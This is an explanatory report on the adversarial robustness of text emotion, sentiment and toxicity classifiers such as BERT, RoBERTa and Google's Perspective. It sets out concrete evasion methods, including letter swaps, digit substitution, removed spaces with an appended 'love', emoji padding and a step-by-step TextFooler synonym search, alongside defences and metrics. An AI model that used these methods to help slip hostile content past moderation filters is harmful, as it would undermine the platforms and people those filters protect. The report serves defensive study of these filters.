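# How well text emotion classifiers withstand adversarial rewording

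## Emotion classifiers and their use as filters

A text emotion classifier labels a piece of writing with emotions such as anger, fear or sadness, and gives each label a score. The closely related sentiment classifier labels a text positive, negative or neutral. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with the sentence "I am furious about the delay", which has negative sentiment and expresses the more specific emotion of anger.

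Researchers use emotion classifiers to study how people write, and website and chatbot operators can also use them in content filters. A content filter is a rule that blocks, flags or demotes a text when a classifier's score passes a threshold. Such a rule gives some writers a reason to change their wording. Adversarial rewording is a change of wording meant to alter the classifier's answer but keep the message. A classifier is robust to the extent that its answers stay the same after such changes.

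### From a sentence to a set of scores

The standard design is a fine-tuned encoder. A tokeniser splits the sentence into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It usually keeps a common word whole but tends to split a misspelled one into several fragments, which is one reason misspelling can disturb a classifier. The encoder, a neural network such as BERT or its successor RoBERTa, converts each token into a long list of numbers and adjusts that list according to the surrounding tokens, so that "cold" gets different numbers in "cold soup" and "cold reply". An output layer combines these numbers into one raw value z for each label, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts each raw value into a score between 0 and 1. A raw value of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and 2 gives about 0.88.

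The encoder has already been trained to fill in hidden words in a very large body of ordinary text. Fine-tuning trains it further on hand-labelled texts, adjusting the network's weights so that scores rise for the labels the annotators chose and fall for the rest. In *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT with a single output layer. In *MRS at SemEval-2025 Task 11*, Afshari, Frost and colleagues (2025) put a two-layer network on top of RoBERTa and treated each emotion as a separate yes-or-no problem.

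The sigmoid function scores each label separately, so a text can score high on both anger and sadness, or low on every label. Other classifiers use the softmax function, which divides e^z for each label by the sum of e^z over all labels, where z is the label's raw score. The softmax scores add up to 1, so when one label's score rises, the combined score of the others falls by the same amount.

An operator still needs a rule for turning scores into labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a comment scores 0.42 for anger, 0.31 for annoyance and 0.20 for neutral. If the operator picks the highest-scoring label, the comment is labeled as anger, but with a threshold of 0.5 it gets no label at all. To evade an anger filter that uses the highest score, a writer has to reword the comment so that another label outscores anger, whereas with a threshold the anger score has to fall below it, whatever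 the other scores are.

The choice of threshold strongly affects how many angry comments a classifier catches and how many it flags wrongly. SamLowe's *roberta base go emotions* documents a widely used RoBERTa classifier trained on Demszky and colleagues' data. Users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face downloaded the classifier about 840,000 times in one month. At the usual threshold of 0.5, its recall for anger is 0.379, meaning that it catches 37.9% of the test comments that human raters called angry. Its precision is 0.652, meaning that 65.2% of the comments it labels angry were angry according to the raters. The test set holds 198 angry comments, so the classifier catches about 75, misses 123 and raises 40 false alarms. With the threshold at 0.15, recall rises to 0.601 and precision falls to 0.454, or about 119 caught and 143 false alarms. Lowering the threshold makes evasion harder,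 since the score has to fall further, but it also flags many more comments that the raters did not consider angry.

### Label schemes and datasets

The most common label schemes come from two psychologists. Paul Ekman proposed six basic emotions: joy, sadness, fear, anger, surprise and disgust. Robert Plutchik's scheme has the same six plus trust and anticipation. Researchers have also built lexicons, which list words and the emotions that people associate with them. According to Afshari and colleagues, the EmoLex lexicon has more than 2,000 terms with Plutchik's labels. Researchers can use a lexicon to define an explicit emotion word precisely, as a word that the lexicon associates with the text's labeled emotion, such as "happy" in a text labeled "joy".

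GoEmotions, the dataset of Demszky and colleagues, has a much finer scheme of 27 emotions plus neutral, including pairs as close as anger and annoyance. It contains 58,009 Reddit comments in English. Three raters labelled each comment, and two more labelled it if the first three had no emotion in common. At least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, but three or more agreed for only 31%. The "correct" label that a classifier has to match, and that an evader tries to steer it away from, is therefore often only a majority opinion.

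ISEAR, an older collection that Demszky and colleagues also used, contains about 8,000 sentences in which some 3,000 people from different cultures describe emotional events in their lives. Each sentence has exactly one label: anger, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, sadness or shame. These reports are useful for testing rewording because an event can convey an emotion that the writer never names.

*DailyDialog* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2017) presents a dataset of everyday conversations, with the turns labelled by hand for emotion and for the speaker's intention. *Fuzzy Fingerprinting Encoder Pre-trained Language Models for Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) counts 13,118 dialogues with 102,879 turns, of which 83.2% are neutral and 1.0% angry. A program that always answered "neutral" would therefore be right on 83.2% of the turns but never find an angry one. This imbalance affects how to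 interpret accuracy figures on DailyDialog. It also affects how to interpret claims that an attack "turned" a text neutral, since a classifier trained on such data tends to predict neutral anyway.

### Accuracy on ordinary text

The best recent benchmark for emotion classifiers is SemEval-2025 Task 11, a competition to which more than 200 teams submitted systems. The organisers' overview, *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025), defines the target as perceived emotion, which is what most people would think the speaker felt. Annotators rated each emotion from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong), and an emotion counted as present if at least two annotators rated it 1 or higher and the average rating exceeded 0.5.

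The organisers ranked the systems by macro-F1. The F1 score for a label is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R). Macro-F1 is the average of these scores over all labels, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one. On English text, a combination of several large language models got the top score of 0.823, while the organisers' fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 0.708. Scores in other languages ranged from 0.926 for Hindi down to 0.325 for Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique.

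A classifier with a macro-F1 above 0.7 can still mislabel many sentences. The RoBERTa classifier in *ITF-NLP at SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Kent and Nindel, 2025) reached 0.75 in English but got at least one label wrong on 1,381 of the 2,767 test sentences, or 49.9%. Each English sentence required five yes-or-no decisions, one per emotion. If each decision were independently right 87% of the time, all five would be right on only about half the sentences. Anger had the lowest F1, at 0.66, and was also the rarest emotion in the training data. Afshari and colleagues also had trouble with anger. They combined RoBERTa with a second model, counting an emotion as present if either model detected it, and this raised macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.766 but left anger at 0.67.

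The finer labels of GoEmotions are harder still. Demszky and colleagues reported a macro-F1 of 0.46 for their BERT classifier, and *Emo Pillars* (2025) raised that to 0.54 with a newer training method. BERT's F1 for individual emotions ranged from 0 for grief to 0.78 for love, 0.80 for amusement and 0.86 for gratitude. Demszky and colleagues observed that the best results came on emotions with words that clearly signal them. In their data, "thanks" and "thank" are the strongest signs of gratitude and "lol" is the strongest sign of amusement, but only two words stand out for grief.

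Label frequency, rater agreement and vocabulary could each explain the figures for gratitude and grief. Gratitude is a common label on which raters agree, while grief is so rare that SamLowe's test set has only six examples of it. The figures therefore don't establish that the classifier mostly spots giveaway words, or that leaving them out would be enough to evade it. Separating the three factors requires an experiment that changes the words and holds the rest fixed.

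Muhammad and colleagues warn that systems built on their datasets may be unreliable on individual texts and on text from a new domain, and should not be used for critical decisions without expert supervision. The warning about individual texts applies to content filters, which classify texts one at a time.

### Emotion scores at work

There are few documented cases of emotion scores being used to decide what happens to a text. One is the making of the GoEmotions dataset. Demszky and colleagues trained a pilot classifier on 2,200 labelled comments and ran it over a large archive of Reddit. They dropped whole subreddits (Reddit's topical forums) in which the classifier labelled more than 30% of comments as neutral, or fewer than 20% as positive, negative or ambiguous. They then removed comments with over-represented emotions until no emotion exceeded the median count. Predicted emotion therefore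 helped determine which comments stayed in, but the team also used other criteria. They removed comments with offensive words from a list, reviewed comments about identity groups by hand, kept only comments of 3 to 30 tokens, and capped the contribution of each subreddit. The comments dated from 2005 to January 2019, and their writers were not trying to evade the filter because they did not know it would exist.

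The other case is EmoClassifiersV1, a set of 25 classifiers that Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab built in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. Each classifier is a prompt with a question about a conversation, which a large language model answers with "yes", "no" or "unsure". Five top-level classifiers detect the broad themes of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence on the chatbot. Twenty narrower ones detect particular signs, such as a user seeking support. A narrower classifier runs only if at least one of the top-level classifiers linked to it is positive; otherwise the system records a "no".

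A narrower classifier runs only if a top-level classifier linked to it fires, so a user whose phrasing triggers none of the linked top-level classifiers also avoids the narrower one. Emotion is again only part of what the system detects, since many of the classifiers look for behaviour, including the chatbot's own (such as calling the user by a pet name). A language classifier first excludes everything that isn't in English. Phang and colleagues used the system to measure, not to block. They made about 36 million classifications over more than 3 million conversations, and they treat the results as descriptive statistics about groups of users, expecting some misclassification.

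An error that averages out in a statistic over millions of conversations can matter a great deal if the same score decides whether one distressed person gets help. In *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) judge that the abilities such measurement relies on are fragile under adversarial conditions. They conclude that language models cannot yet replace clinical judgment where the stakes are high.

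Neither case is a live filter that blocks posts based on an emotion score alone. That design is a simplification, useful because it isolates the part of the system that rewording targets. A real operator would probably also use user reports, account history and word lists, so a post reworded to evade the classifier might still be caught.

### One angry sentence in six wordings

The sentences below are constructed for illustration. They have no measured scores, and how a given classifier would label them is an open matter.

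| Version | Constructed sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | I am furious that you lied to me about the money again. |
| Misspelled | I am furi0us that you lyed to me about the money again. |
| Synonyms | I am livid that you deceived me about the cash again. |
| Euphemism | I am not best pleased that you were economical with the truth about the money again. |
| Sarcasm | How wonderful, another of your honest little stories about the money. |
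| Neutral | The information you gave me about the money was inaccurate again. |

A human reader easily understands the misspellings, but the tokeniser no longer produces the familiar tokens for "furious" and "lied". The synonyms are correct English and about as angry as the original, so they should cause a classifier to make errors only if it has learned a weaker link between anger and the new words than between anger and the old ones. The euphemism keeps the accusation but replaces the open anger with a stock understatement that contains a word for pleasure. The sarcastic version goes further. Its emotion words ("wonderful", "honest") point to a different emotion from the one it conveys, which makes it a misleading text.

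If readers still sense anger in the neutrally worded version, it is an implicit text, meaning one that conveys an emotion without any word that names or suggests it, and a classifier that labels it "neutral" is wrong. If most readers sense no anger, "neutral" is correct by SemEval-2025's perceived-emotion standard, but the accusation still reaches its recipient. In that case, the filter has worked for an operator who wanted to stop angry writing, but not for one who was using anger as a stand-in for hostile accusations.

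### Measuring an evasion

The evader wants to reword a text so that it keeps its message but the classifier labels it differently. For a threshold filter, this means getting a score below the threshold. How hard this is depends on what the evader knows. In a white-box attack, the evader has the classifier's internal parameters and can calculate which words contribute most to the score. In a black-box attack, the evader sees only the outputs and must find the vulnerable words by trial and error. Exact scores make this search much easier, because the evader can see whether a change helped even when the label stayed the same. An evader who cannot query the target at all can build an example against another model and hope that it also works on the target, which is called transfer.

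The attack success rate is the share of texts classified correctly before an attack that the classifier gets wrong afterwards. Robust accuracy is the share of all texts that the classifier still gets right after the attack.

Suppose a classifier labels 160 of 200 test texts correctly, an accuracy of 80%, and an attack makes it mislabel 120 of those 160. The attack success rate is 120/160, or 75%. The classifier still labels 40 texts correctly, so its robust accuracy is 40/200, or 20%. If the attack leaves alone the texts that were already mislabeled, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy times one minus the attack success rate, which here is 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20.

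The measures can rank two classifiers differently, and an attack success rate is hard to interpret without the classifier's accuracy before the attack. A weaker classifier might label 120 of the 200 texts correctly and lose 84 of them to the attack. Its attack success rate would be 70%, which looks better than 75%, but it would still label only 36 texts correctly, a robust accuracy of 18%.

Attack success rates leave out the texts a classifier already missed, which matters more for emotion classifiers than for most because they miss so many. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier that SamLowe documents misses about 123 of 198 angry comments without any attack. If an attack succeeded against 75% of the other 75, the classifier would catch only about 19. The published attack success rate would be 75%, but about 90% of the angry comments would get through the filter, most of which it would have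 missed without the attack.

Both measures are meaningful only if the rewording preserves the message, since replacing every text with a remark about the weather would also produce a high attack success rate. A study of adversarial rewording of emotional text therefore needs to check, preferably with human readers, that the rewritten text still says the same thing and still conveys the same feeling.

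### Direct and borrowed evidence

Only a few studies directly test emotion classifiers against adversarial rewording, including one that uses rephrased GoEmotions comments. Most measured attacks and defences involve classifiers of sentiment, toxicity (abusive or insulting language) or misinformation.

Research on other text classifiers is relevant here because many of them share the tokeniser, encoder and output layer described above. A weakness in how an encoder handles a misspelling or a rare synonym should therefore appear whatever the labels are. Sentiment classification is especially close to emotion classification. When Demszky and colleagues grouped their 27 emotions into positive, negative and ambiguous and kept neutral as it was, the same BERT design reached a macro-F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.46 on the full set of labels.

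That gap also suggests that robustness figures from sentiment classifiers may overstate how robust emotion classifiers are. Coarse labels are easier to get right and probably harder to change by rewording, because related emotions are hard to tell apart. In Kent and Nindel's English results, 41 of the 70 errors on sentences labelled only with sadness involved a prediction of fear. A rewording that changes a text's label from anger to sadness defeats an anger filter, but a sentiment classifier would label the text negative before and after.

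Toxicity corresponds less closely to emotion, since a person can insult someone calmly or be furious without insulting anyone, as in the constructed sentence about the money. Misinformation corresponds even less closely, because a false claim is still false after it is reworded and its correct label stays the same. Phrasing is part of what an emotion classifier has to measure, so rewording a sentence can remove the anger and change the correct label.

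## The first evasions of text filters, by misspelling and added words

The simplest way to score a text for emotion is to count words from a list. *Crowdsourcing a Word-Emotion Association Lexicon* (2013) describes one such list, EmoLex. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged which of Plutchik's eight emotions they associated with each term. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) gives EmoLex's size as about 14,000 English terms, far more than the 2,000 that Afshari and colleagues mention. Each entry has ten scores of 0 or 1, eight for the emotions and two for positive and negative sentiment.

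The workers judged each sense of a word separately, and the lexicon gives the word every emotion that any of its senses had. A word that suggests fear in only one sense therefore counts towards fear wherever it occurs.

### Scoring by counting

A basic anger score is the number of anger words in a text divided by the total number of words. If the lexicon links "furious" and "lied" to anger, the invented sentence "I am furious that you lied to me about the money again" has two anger words out of 12. It would score 0.17, and a filter with a threshold of 0.10 would block it.

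Adding "not" before "furious" gives a score of 2/13, or 0.15, so the filter still blocks the sentence even though the writer now denies being furious. Misspelling the two anger words as "furi0us" and "lyed" lowers the score to 0, because neither string is in the lexicon. Adding ten harmless words to the end of the original sentence lowers its score to 2/22, or 0.09, and the filter lets it through even though it still contains both anger words.

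A classifier that learns from labelled examples could in principle avoid all three errors by learning that "not" affects the words after it, that a common misspelling means the same as the correct word, and that some words have no bearing on the label. Whether it learns this depends on the training examples and on how it splits up the text.

### Small edits to insults on Perspective

The best-known early test involved Perspective, a free toxicity classifier from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Perspective scores how likely a comment is to be rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Its developers trained it on millions of comments that panels of ten people had rated.

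In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine insulting phrases from the service's demonstration website and edited the insults by hand. They could see only the scores, which makes this a black-box attack. The table gives five of the phrases, with toxicity scores from 24 February 2017.

| Phrase | Edit to the insult | Original | Edited | Negated with "not" |
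|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's stupid and wrong | Two letters swapped | 89% | 17% | 83% |
| They are stupid and ignorant with no class | Dot inside two words | 91% | 11% | 84% |
| If they voted for Hilary they are idiots | Dot inside the word | 90% | 12% | 81% |
| Anyone who voted for Trump is a moron | Dot inside the word | 80% | 13% | 65% |
| Screw you trump supporters | Spaces between letters | 79% | 17% | 68% |

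Across all nine phrases, the edits cut scores from 79–91% to 2–20%. Negating an insult did little to lower its score: "Anyone who voted for Trump is not a moron" still scored 65%. The learned classifier thus made two of the same errors as the word counter.

The nine successful examples were hand-picked, so they don't give an attack success rate. Hosseini and colleagues also found Perspective somewhat robust to random misspellings, so an evader had to try several edits to find one that worked. But an edit that worked in one phrase was likely to work in another, so the evader had to find it only once per word.

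Perspective soon improved on these examples. *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano, 2018) compared Perspective's scores from February and September 2017. The insults scored higher in September and the negated versions scored lower, though still above 50%. *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) repeated Hosseini and colleagues' edits, and the edited phrases scored between 38% and 94%.

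Perspective still runs, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets its last day as 31 December 2026. Its model has changed since 2017, and Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, criticise Jigsaw for retraining it without version numbers or a record of changes. They cite researchers who rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version and got 49% fewer toxic labels. A Perspective score is therefore hard to interpret without its date, and the 2017 scores are weak evidence of how the service would handle the same edits now.

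### Seven hate-speech models and the word "love"

Gröndahl and colleagues ran a much larger test, on seven hate-speech classifiers that they rebuilt from earlier papers. Two were character-level models trained on personal attacks on Wikipedia. They take runs of one to five characters as input. The other five were word-level models trained on tweets. A word-level model has a fixed vocabulary and treats any word outside it as "unknown".

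In each attack, a program swapped two inner letters of a word, replaced letters with similar-looking digits, added or removed spaces, or appended 10 to 50 unrelated words. The table gives the F1 score on hateful texts for five of the seven models (CNN+GRU and LSTM are types of neural network).

| Model | No attack | Swapped letters | Digits for letters | Spaces removed | Common words appended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
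| Character-level logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Character-level neural network | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Word-level CNN+GRU | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Word-level LSTM | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Word-level logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.48 |

Removing the spaces from a comment defeats a word-level model because the whole comment becomes one unknown word. A character-level model loses only the runs of characters that included a space. Swapped letters also do less damage to a character-level model. When "disgraceful" is misspelled as "disgarceful", five of its nine three-letter runs survive, whereas a word-level model loses the whole word.

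The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because both character-level models were trained on Wikipedia comments and all the word-level ones on tweets. Gröndahl and colleagues found that the training data strongly influenced resistance to attack, so it may account for some of the difference in the table.

The attack that gave the paper its title removes every space and adds the word "love". It reduced the F1 of all five word-level models to 0.01 or less and that of the two character-level models to 0.52 and 0.55. It also lowered the Perspective scores of all nine of Hosseini and colleagues' phrases to below 40%, the service's upper limit for "unlikely to be considered toxic".

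The role of "love" in this is less clear than the paper's title suggests. Removing spaces alone had already reduced the word-level models to 0.01 or less and the character-level models to 0.54 and 0.56, so adding the word made almost no difference. Gröndahl and colleagues included it in case a model associated unknown words with hate. They didn't report testing either change alone on Perspective. They acknowledge that removing spaces makes a text harder to read, but they didn't measure how well people could still read it.

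### How added words dilute the evidence

The last column of the table gives better evidence on added words, because the original text is intact there and the scores still mostly drop. The mechanism is easiest to follow in logistic regression, which gives each feature of a text a weight, adds up the weights and puts the sum through the sigmoid function. In an invented example, the hateful words in a comment add 3 and everything else subtracts 1, so the sum is 2 and the score is 0.88. Appending a word with a weight of −2.5 lowers the sum to −0.5 and the score to 0.38. The comment is as hateful as before, but a filter with a threshold of 0.5 now lets it through.

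Gröndahl and colleagues describe classifiers' vulnerability to added harmless words as a confusion of prevalence with presence. A comment is hateful if any part of it is hateful, however much harmless text surrounds that part, but a classifier scores the text as a whole. Adding words does not defeat a rule that blocks any comment containing a listed word, although misspelling the listed word easily does.

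The added words do not have to be pleasant. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) describes an algorithm that searches for a few words to put in front of any text, using a lexicon to exclude sentiment words. One three-word string cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%.

Dilution should affect emotion classifiers too. With softmax scores, which sum to one, an added word can lower the anger score just by raising the love score. Sigmoid scores are computed separately, so the word has to lower the anger score directly.

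The presence of hostile words is also a worse guide to emotion than to hate. An insult followed by a compliment is still an insult, but an angry message that ends warmly may actually be less angry. An unrelated "love" added after the last full stop probably changes nothing for a reader, while "Love you anyway" might make the message seem much less angry.

### Emoji around unchanged text

That problem is acute for *Emoti-Attack* (Zhang, 2025), the most recent attack of this kind and one of the few aimed directly at emotion classifiers. It adds sequences of emoji around a text without changing its words. Zhang tested it on BERT, RoBERTa and five large language models, using texts from the GoEmotions and Tweet Emoji datasets.

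The attack Zhang calls "zero-perturbation" leaves the words unchanged but may change the emotion. People use emoji largely to show how they mean what they write. If a row of laughing faces follows "I am furious that you lied to me about the money again", many readers will take the sentence as a joke or as sarcasm. A classifier that changes its answer from anger to amusement may then be right, in which case the change should not count as a successful attack.

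Zhang checked for emotional consistency with an auxiliary sentiment model rather than human readers. A sentiment model doesn't distinguish anger from sadness, and emoji may mislead it as well as the target classifier. The study doesn't report the classifiers' accuracy before the attack, so robust accuracy can't be calculated from its success rates. It also tests no defence. The results are reasonable evidence that emoji can change a classifier's output, but weak evidence that the changed outputs are wrong.

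### Correcting the spelling first

The obvious defence against misspelling is text normalisation, which restores disguised words to their plain form before the text is classified. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano did this for Perspective. Their program compares the text with a list of toxic terms, allowing for look-alike symbols, repeated letters and stray punctuation, and replaces close matches with the listed term.

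The test used 1,000 disguised variants of each of 24 toxic comments at each of two levels of corruption. Without the defence, the average score fell below 0.5 for 18 of the 24 comments at the lower level and 22 at the higher. With the defence, the average stayed within 0.03 of the original score for 21 comments at the lower level and 20 at the higher, and the largest gap was 0.26. The defence made processing take about twice as long.

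The test favoured the defence, because the list of toxic terms came from the same 24 comments. In real use, the operator would have to list the terms in advance, which is feasible for common insults but harder for anger, because people can express it in almost any words.

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, tested a defence that needs no such list. They mainly attacked a BERT sentiment classifier for film reviews, which has the same basic design as the BERT emotion classifiers described earlier. Their attack adds, drops, swaps or replaces a character inside a word, trying every permitted edit until the classification changes. Human readers found the sentiment preserved in 48 of 50 attacked and misclassified reviews, compared with 49 of 50 unedited ones.

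The defence is a separate network that predicts the intended word from its first letter, its last letter, the letters in between regardless of order, and the rest of the sentence. When it can't identify a word, it either uses a second network with a larger vocabulary or substitutes a neutral word such as "a".

| Defence for the BERT sentiment classifier | No attack | One character edited | Two characters edited |
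|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Ordinary spell checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Word recogniser with larger vocabulary | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Word recogniser with neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Editing one character makes the undefended classifier mislabel about 49% of the reviews it had labelled correctly, and the best defence reduces that to about 15%. Swapping letters stops working entirely, because the recogniser doesn't use the order of a word's inner letters.

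Training the classifier on attacked examples with their correct labels, known as adversarial training, hardly helped, because the attacker could always switch to a word the training hadn't covered. It worked much better for Gröndahl and colleagues, raising their LSTM's score from 0.40 to 0.66 on swapped letters and from 0.27 to 0.68 on appended words. But their attacker made random changes and didn't search for the most damaging one.

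In an anger filter, the neutral-word version deletes the evidence of anger if an evader disguises "furious" so well that the recogniser cannot identify it. It could also delete slang and coded spellings that a community has adopted as vocabulary, unless the recogniser has learned them.

### Reading characters instead of words

Pruthi and colleagues also contradict the advice to prefer character-level models. Editing one character cut a character-level sentiment model's accuracy from 70.3% to 32.6%, while a word-level model's accuracy fell only from 79.2% to 58.6%.

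The difference probably comes from the kind of attacker. A word-level model treats nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" as the same unknown word, so an evader who tries 50 of them learns little more than from trying one. A character-level model treats each misspelling as a new input, and one of the 50 may happen to work. Character-level input therefore seems to help against people who misspell words without testing the result, and to hurt against those who can test many versions on the filter. Hosseini and colleagues proposed limiting how often a user can try again, which would matter more for a character-level model.

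BERT-style classifiers split text into word fragments, which places them between word-level and character-level models. Pruthi and colleagues found them about as vulnerable as character-level models. In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) tried nine kinds of character-level attack, including edits based on how letters look or sound, and reported that RoBERTa failed on them.

Jigsaw moved Perspective to character-level input. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe a model that reads the raw bytes of a text without a tokeniser. They report that it outperformed strong baselines in an evaluation that included readable obfuscation and hate expressed with emoji. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) tested the updated service on examples that are adversarial in meaning, and still found "troubling shortcomings"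 in several categories of toxicity. Better handling of characters can't be expected to help with such examples, or against an evader who replaces a telltale word with a correctly spelled synonym.

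## Automated synonym attacks on sentiment classifiers

A synonym attack replaces a few words of a text with correctly spelled words of similar meaning, so spelling correction doesn't help against it. Researchers have mostly tested automated attacks, in which a program tries many replacements and keeps the ones that change the classifier's score. The main studies attacked sentiment classifiers, and a few attacked hate speech or cyberbullying classifiers, but none attacked an emotion classifier.

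### How the search works

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an early program of this kind, a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of altered texts and improves it over many rounds. The best-known program is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* TextFooler is a black-box attack, but it needs the classifier's scores as well as its labels.

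TextFooler first ranks the words of a text by how much the classifier relies on them. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the score of the correct label falls. Let F_Y(X) be the score of the correct label Y on the text X, and let X∖w be the text without the word w. If the classifier still answers Y after the deletion, the importance of w is

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the deletion changes the answer to another label Z, the formula adds the rise in the score of Z:

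I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

The program then works down the ranking, skipping function words such as "the" and "when". For each remaining word it takes four steps.

1. It lists up to 50 near-synonyms. Every word in its vocabulary has a vector (a list of numbers), and the program picks the words whose vectors point in nearly the same direction. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, and Jin and colleagues set the minimum at 0.7.
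2. It drops candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the new sentence with the old one. For this it uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into one vector. Candidates below a set similarity drop out.
4. It sends the surviving versions to the classifier. If any of them changes the label, the program keeps the one most similar to the original text and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the correct label's score the most and goes on to the next word.

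Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "The plot is dull and the acting is wooden" a negative score of 0.90 and a positive score of 0.10. Removing "wooden" lowers the negative score to 0.70, so that word's importance is 0.20. Removing "dull" lowers the negative score to 0.40 and raises the positive score to 0.60. Because this changes the label, both score changes count toward the importance of "dull", which is (0.90 − 0.40) + (0.60 − 0.10) = 1.00. The program therefore tries to replace "dull" first.

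The part-of-speech filter removes "boredom", and the sentence check removes "blunt", which means "dull" only when the subject is a knife. Of the two words left, "boring" gives a negative score of 0.93 and "drab" gives 0.62. Neither changes the label, so the program keeps "drab" and moves on to "wooden". Replacing it with "stiff" lowers the negative score to 0.45, and the search stops. "The plot is drab and the acting is stiff" is about as harsh as the original, but the classifier now labels it positive.

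### Results against BERT

Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on 1,000 test texts from each of several datasets. The table gives the results for BERT on the three sentiment datasets, with success rates calculated from the two accuracy figures.

| Dataset | Average length | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success rate | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (sentences from film reviews) | 20 words | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 166 |
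| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 215 words | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 words | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93.2% | 13.9% | 827 |

The ranking step matters greatly. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in the MR sentences but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3%. To rank the words, an attacker must see exact scores and send the classifier hundreds of versions of one text. An operator who hides the scores, or limits repeated attempts as Hosseini and colleagues proposed for Perspective, would make this particular search much harder.

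TextFooler is of little use to an attacker who can't query the target classifier. Jin and colleagues tested one classifier on IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool another. BERT correctly labelled 88% to 90% of the reviews altered to fool two simpler networks, close to its ordinary accuracy. The simpler networks correctly labelled 84% to 85% of the reviews altered to fool BERT.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words by masking them instead of deleting them, and uses BERT to find replacements that suit the whole sentence, whereas TextFooler looks up each word in isolation. BERT also produces antonyms, since "good" and "bad" fit the same sentences, so the attack filters them out when the target is a sentiment classifier. On IMDB, it reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.4%, compared with 13.6% for TextFooler, and it changed fewer words (4.4%) with fewer queries (454).

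### Open models on Hugging Face

In *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) attacked 20 text classifiers from Hugging Face, whose monthly downloads ranged from 64 to several million. They altered 400 English reviews using six attacks, including TextFooler and a similar synonym attack called PWWS. The average success rate was 52.7% overall, ranging from 30% against the most robust model to 78% against the least robust. TextFooler and PWWS succeeded most often.

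The range is hard to interpret. Qin and colleagues calculate the success rate as the share of all altered texts that a model mislabels, including any it would have mislabelled without the changes. Several of the models were also unsuited to the test because they classify Japanese or Chinese text, or detect hate speech or signs of suicidal thinking, so it is unclear what the correct label for an English film review would be. The study gives better evidence that synonym attacks outperform the other types than of how often they succeed.

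Qin and colleagues also studied transfer in ten pairs of models, where one model in each pair was a fine-tuned version of the other. When an attack on a text beat the original model, it also beat the fine-tuned one 78.6% of the time, compared with about 58% for texts in general. Many operators build their filters by fine-tuning a public model, and an evader who knew which one could practise on it. The evader would then be in a much better position than in Jin and colleagues' transfer test, where the networks had little in common.

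### Changing a single word

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) noticed that about half of TextFooler's successful examples on MR (49%) changed only one word. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, they propose two measures of how exposed a classifier is to such changes. The flip capability of a word, κ, is the share of correctly classified sentences whose label changes when that word replaces some other word in the sentence. The robustness of a classifier, ρ, is the share of all sentence-word pairs in which no such replacement changes the label. It follows that

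ρ = 1 − (average κ over the vocabulary)

For example, two sentences and three words make six pairs. If one word can flip both sentences and the others can flip neither, the κ values are 1, 0 and 0, and ρ is 4/6, or 0.67.

For a BERT classifier trained on MR, ρ was 83.8%, so an average word could flip the label of about 16% of the sentences. The most powerful 0.1% of words could flip up to 49%. Both measures include flips where the meaning changed and the new label is correct, as when "bad" replaces "good". A ρ below 100% is not a fault in itself, because a classifier that no single word could flip would miss these changes in meaning.

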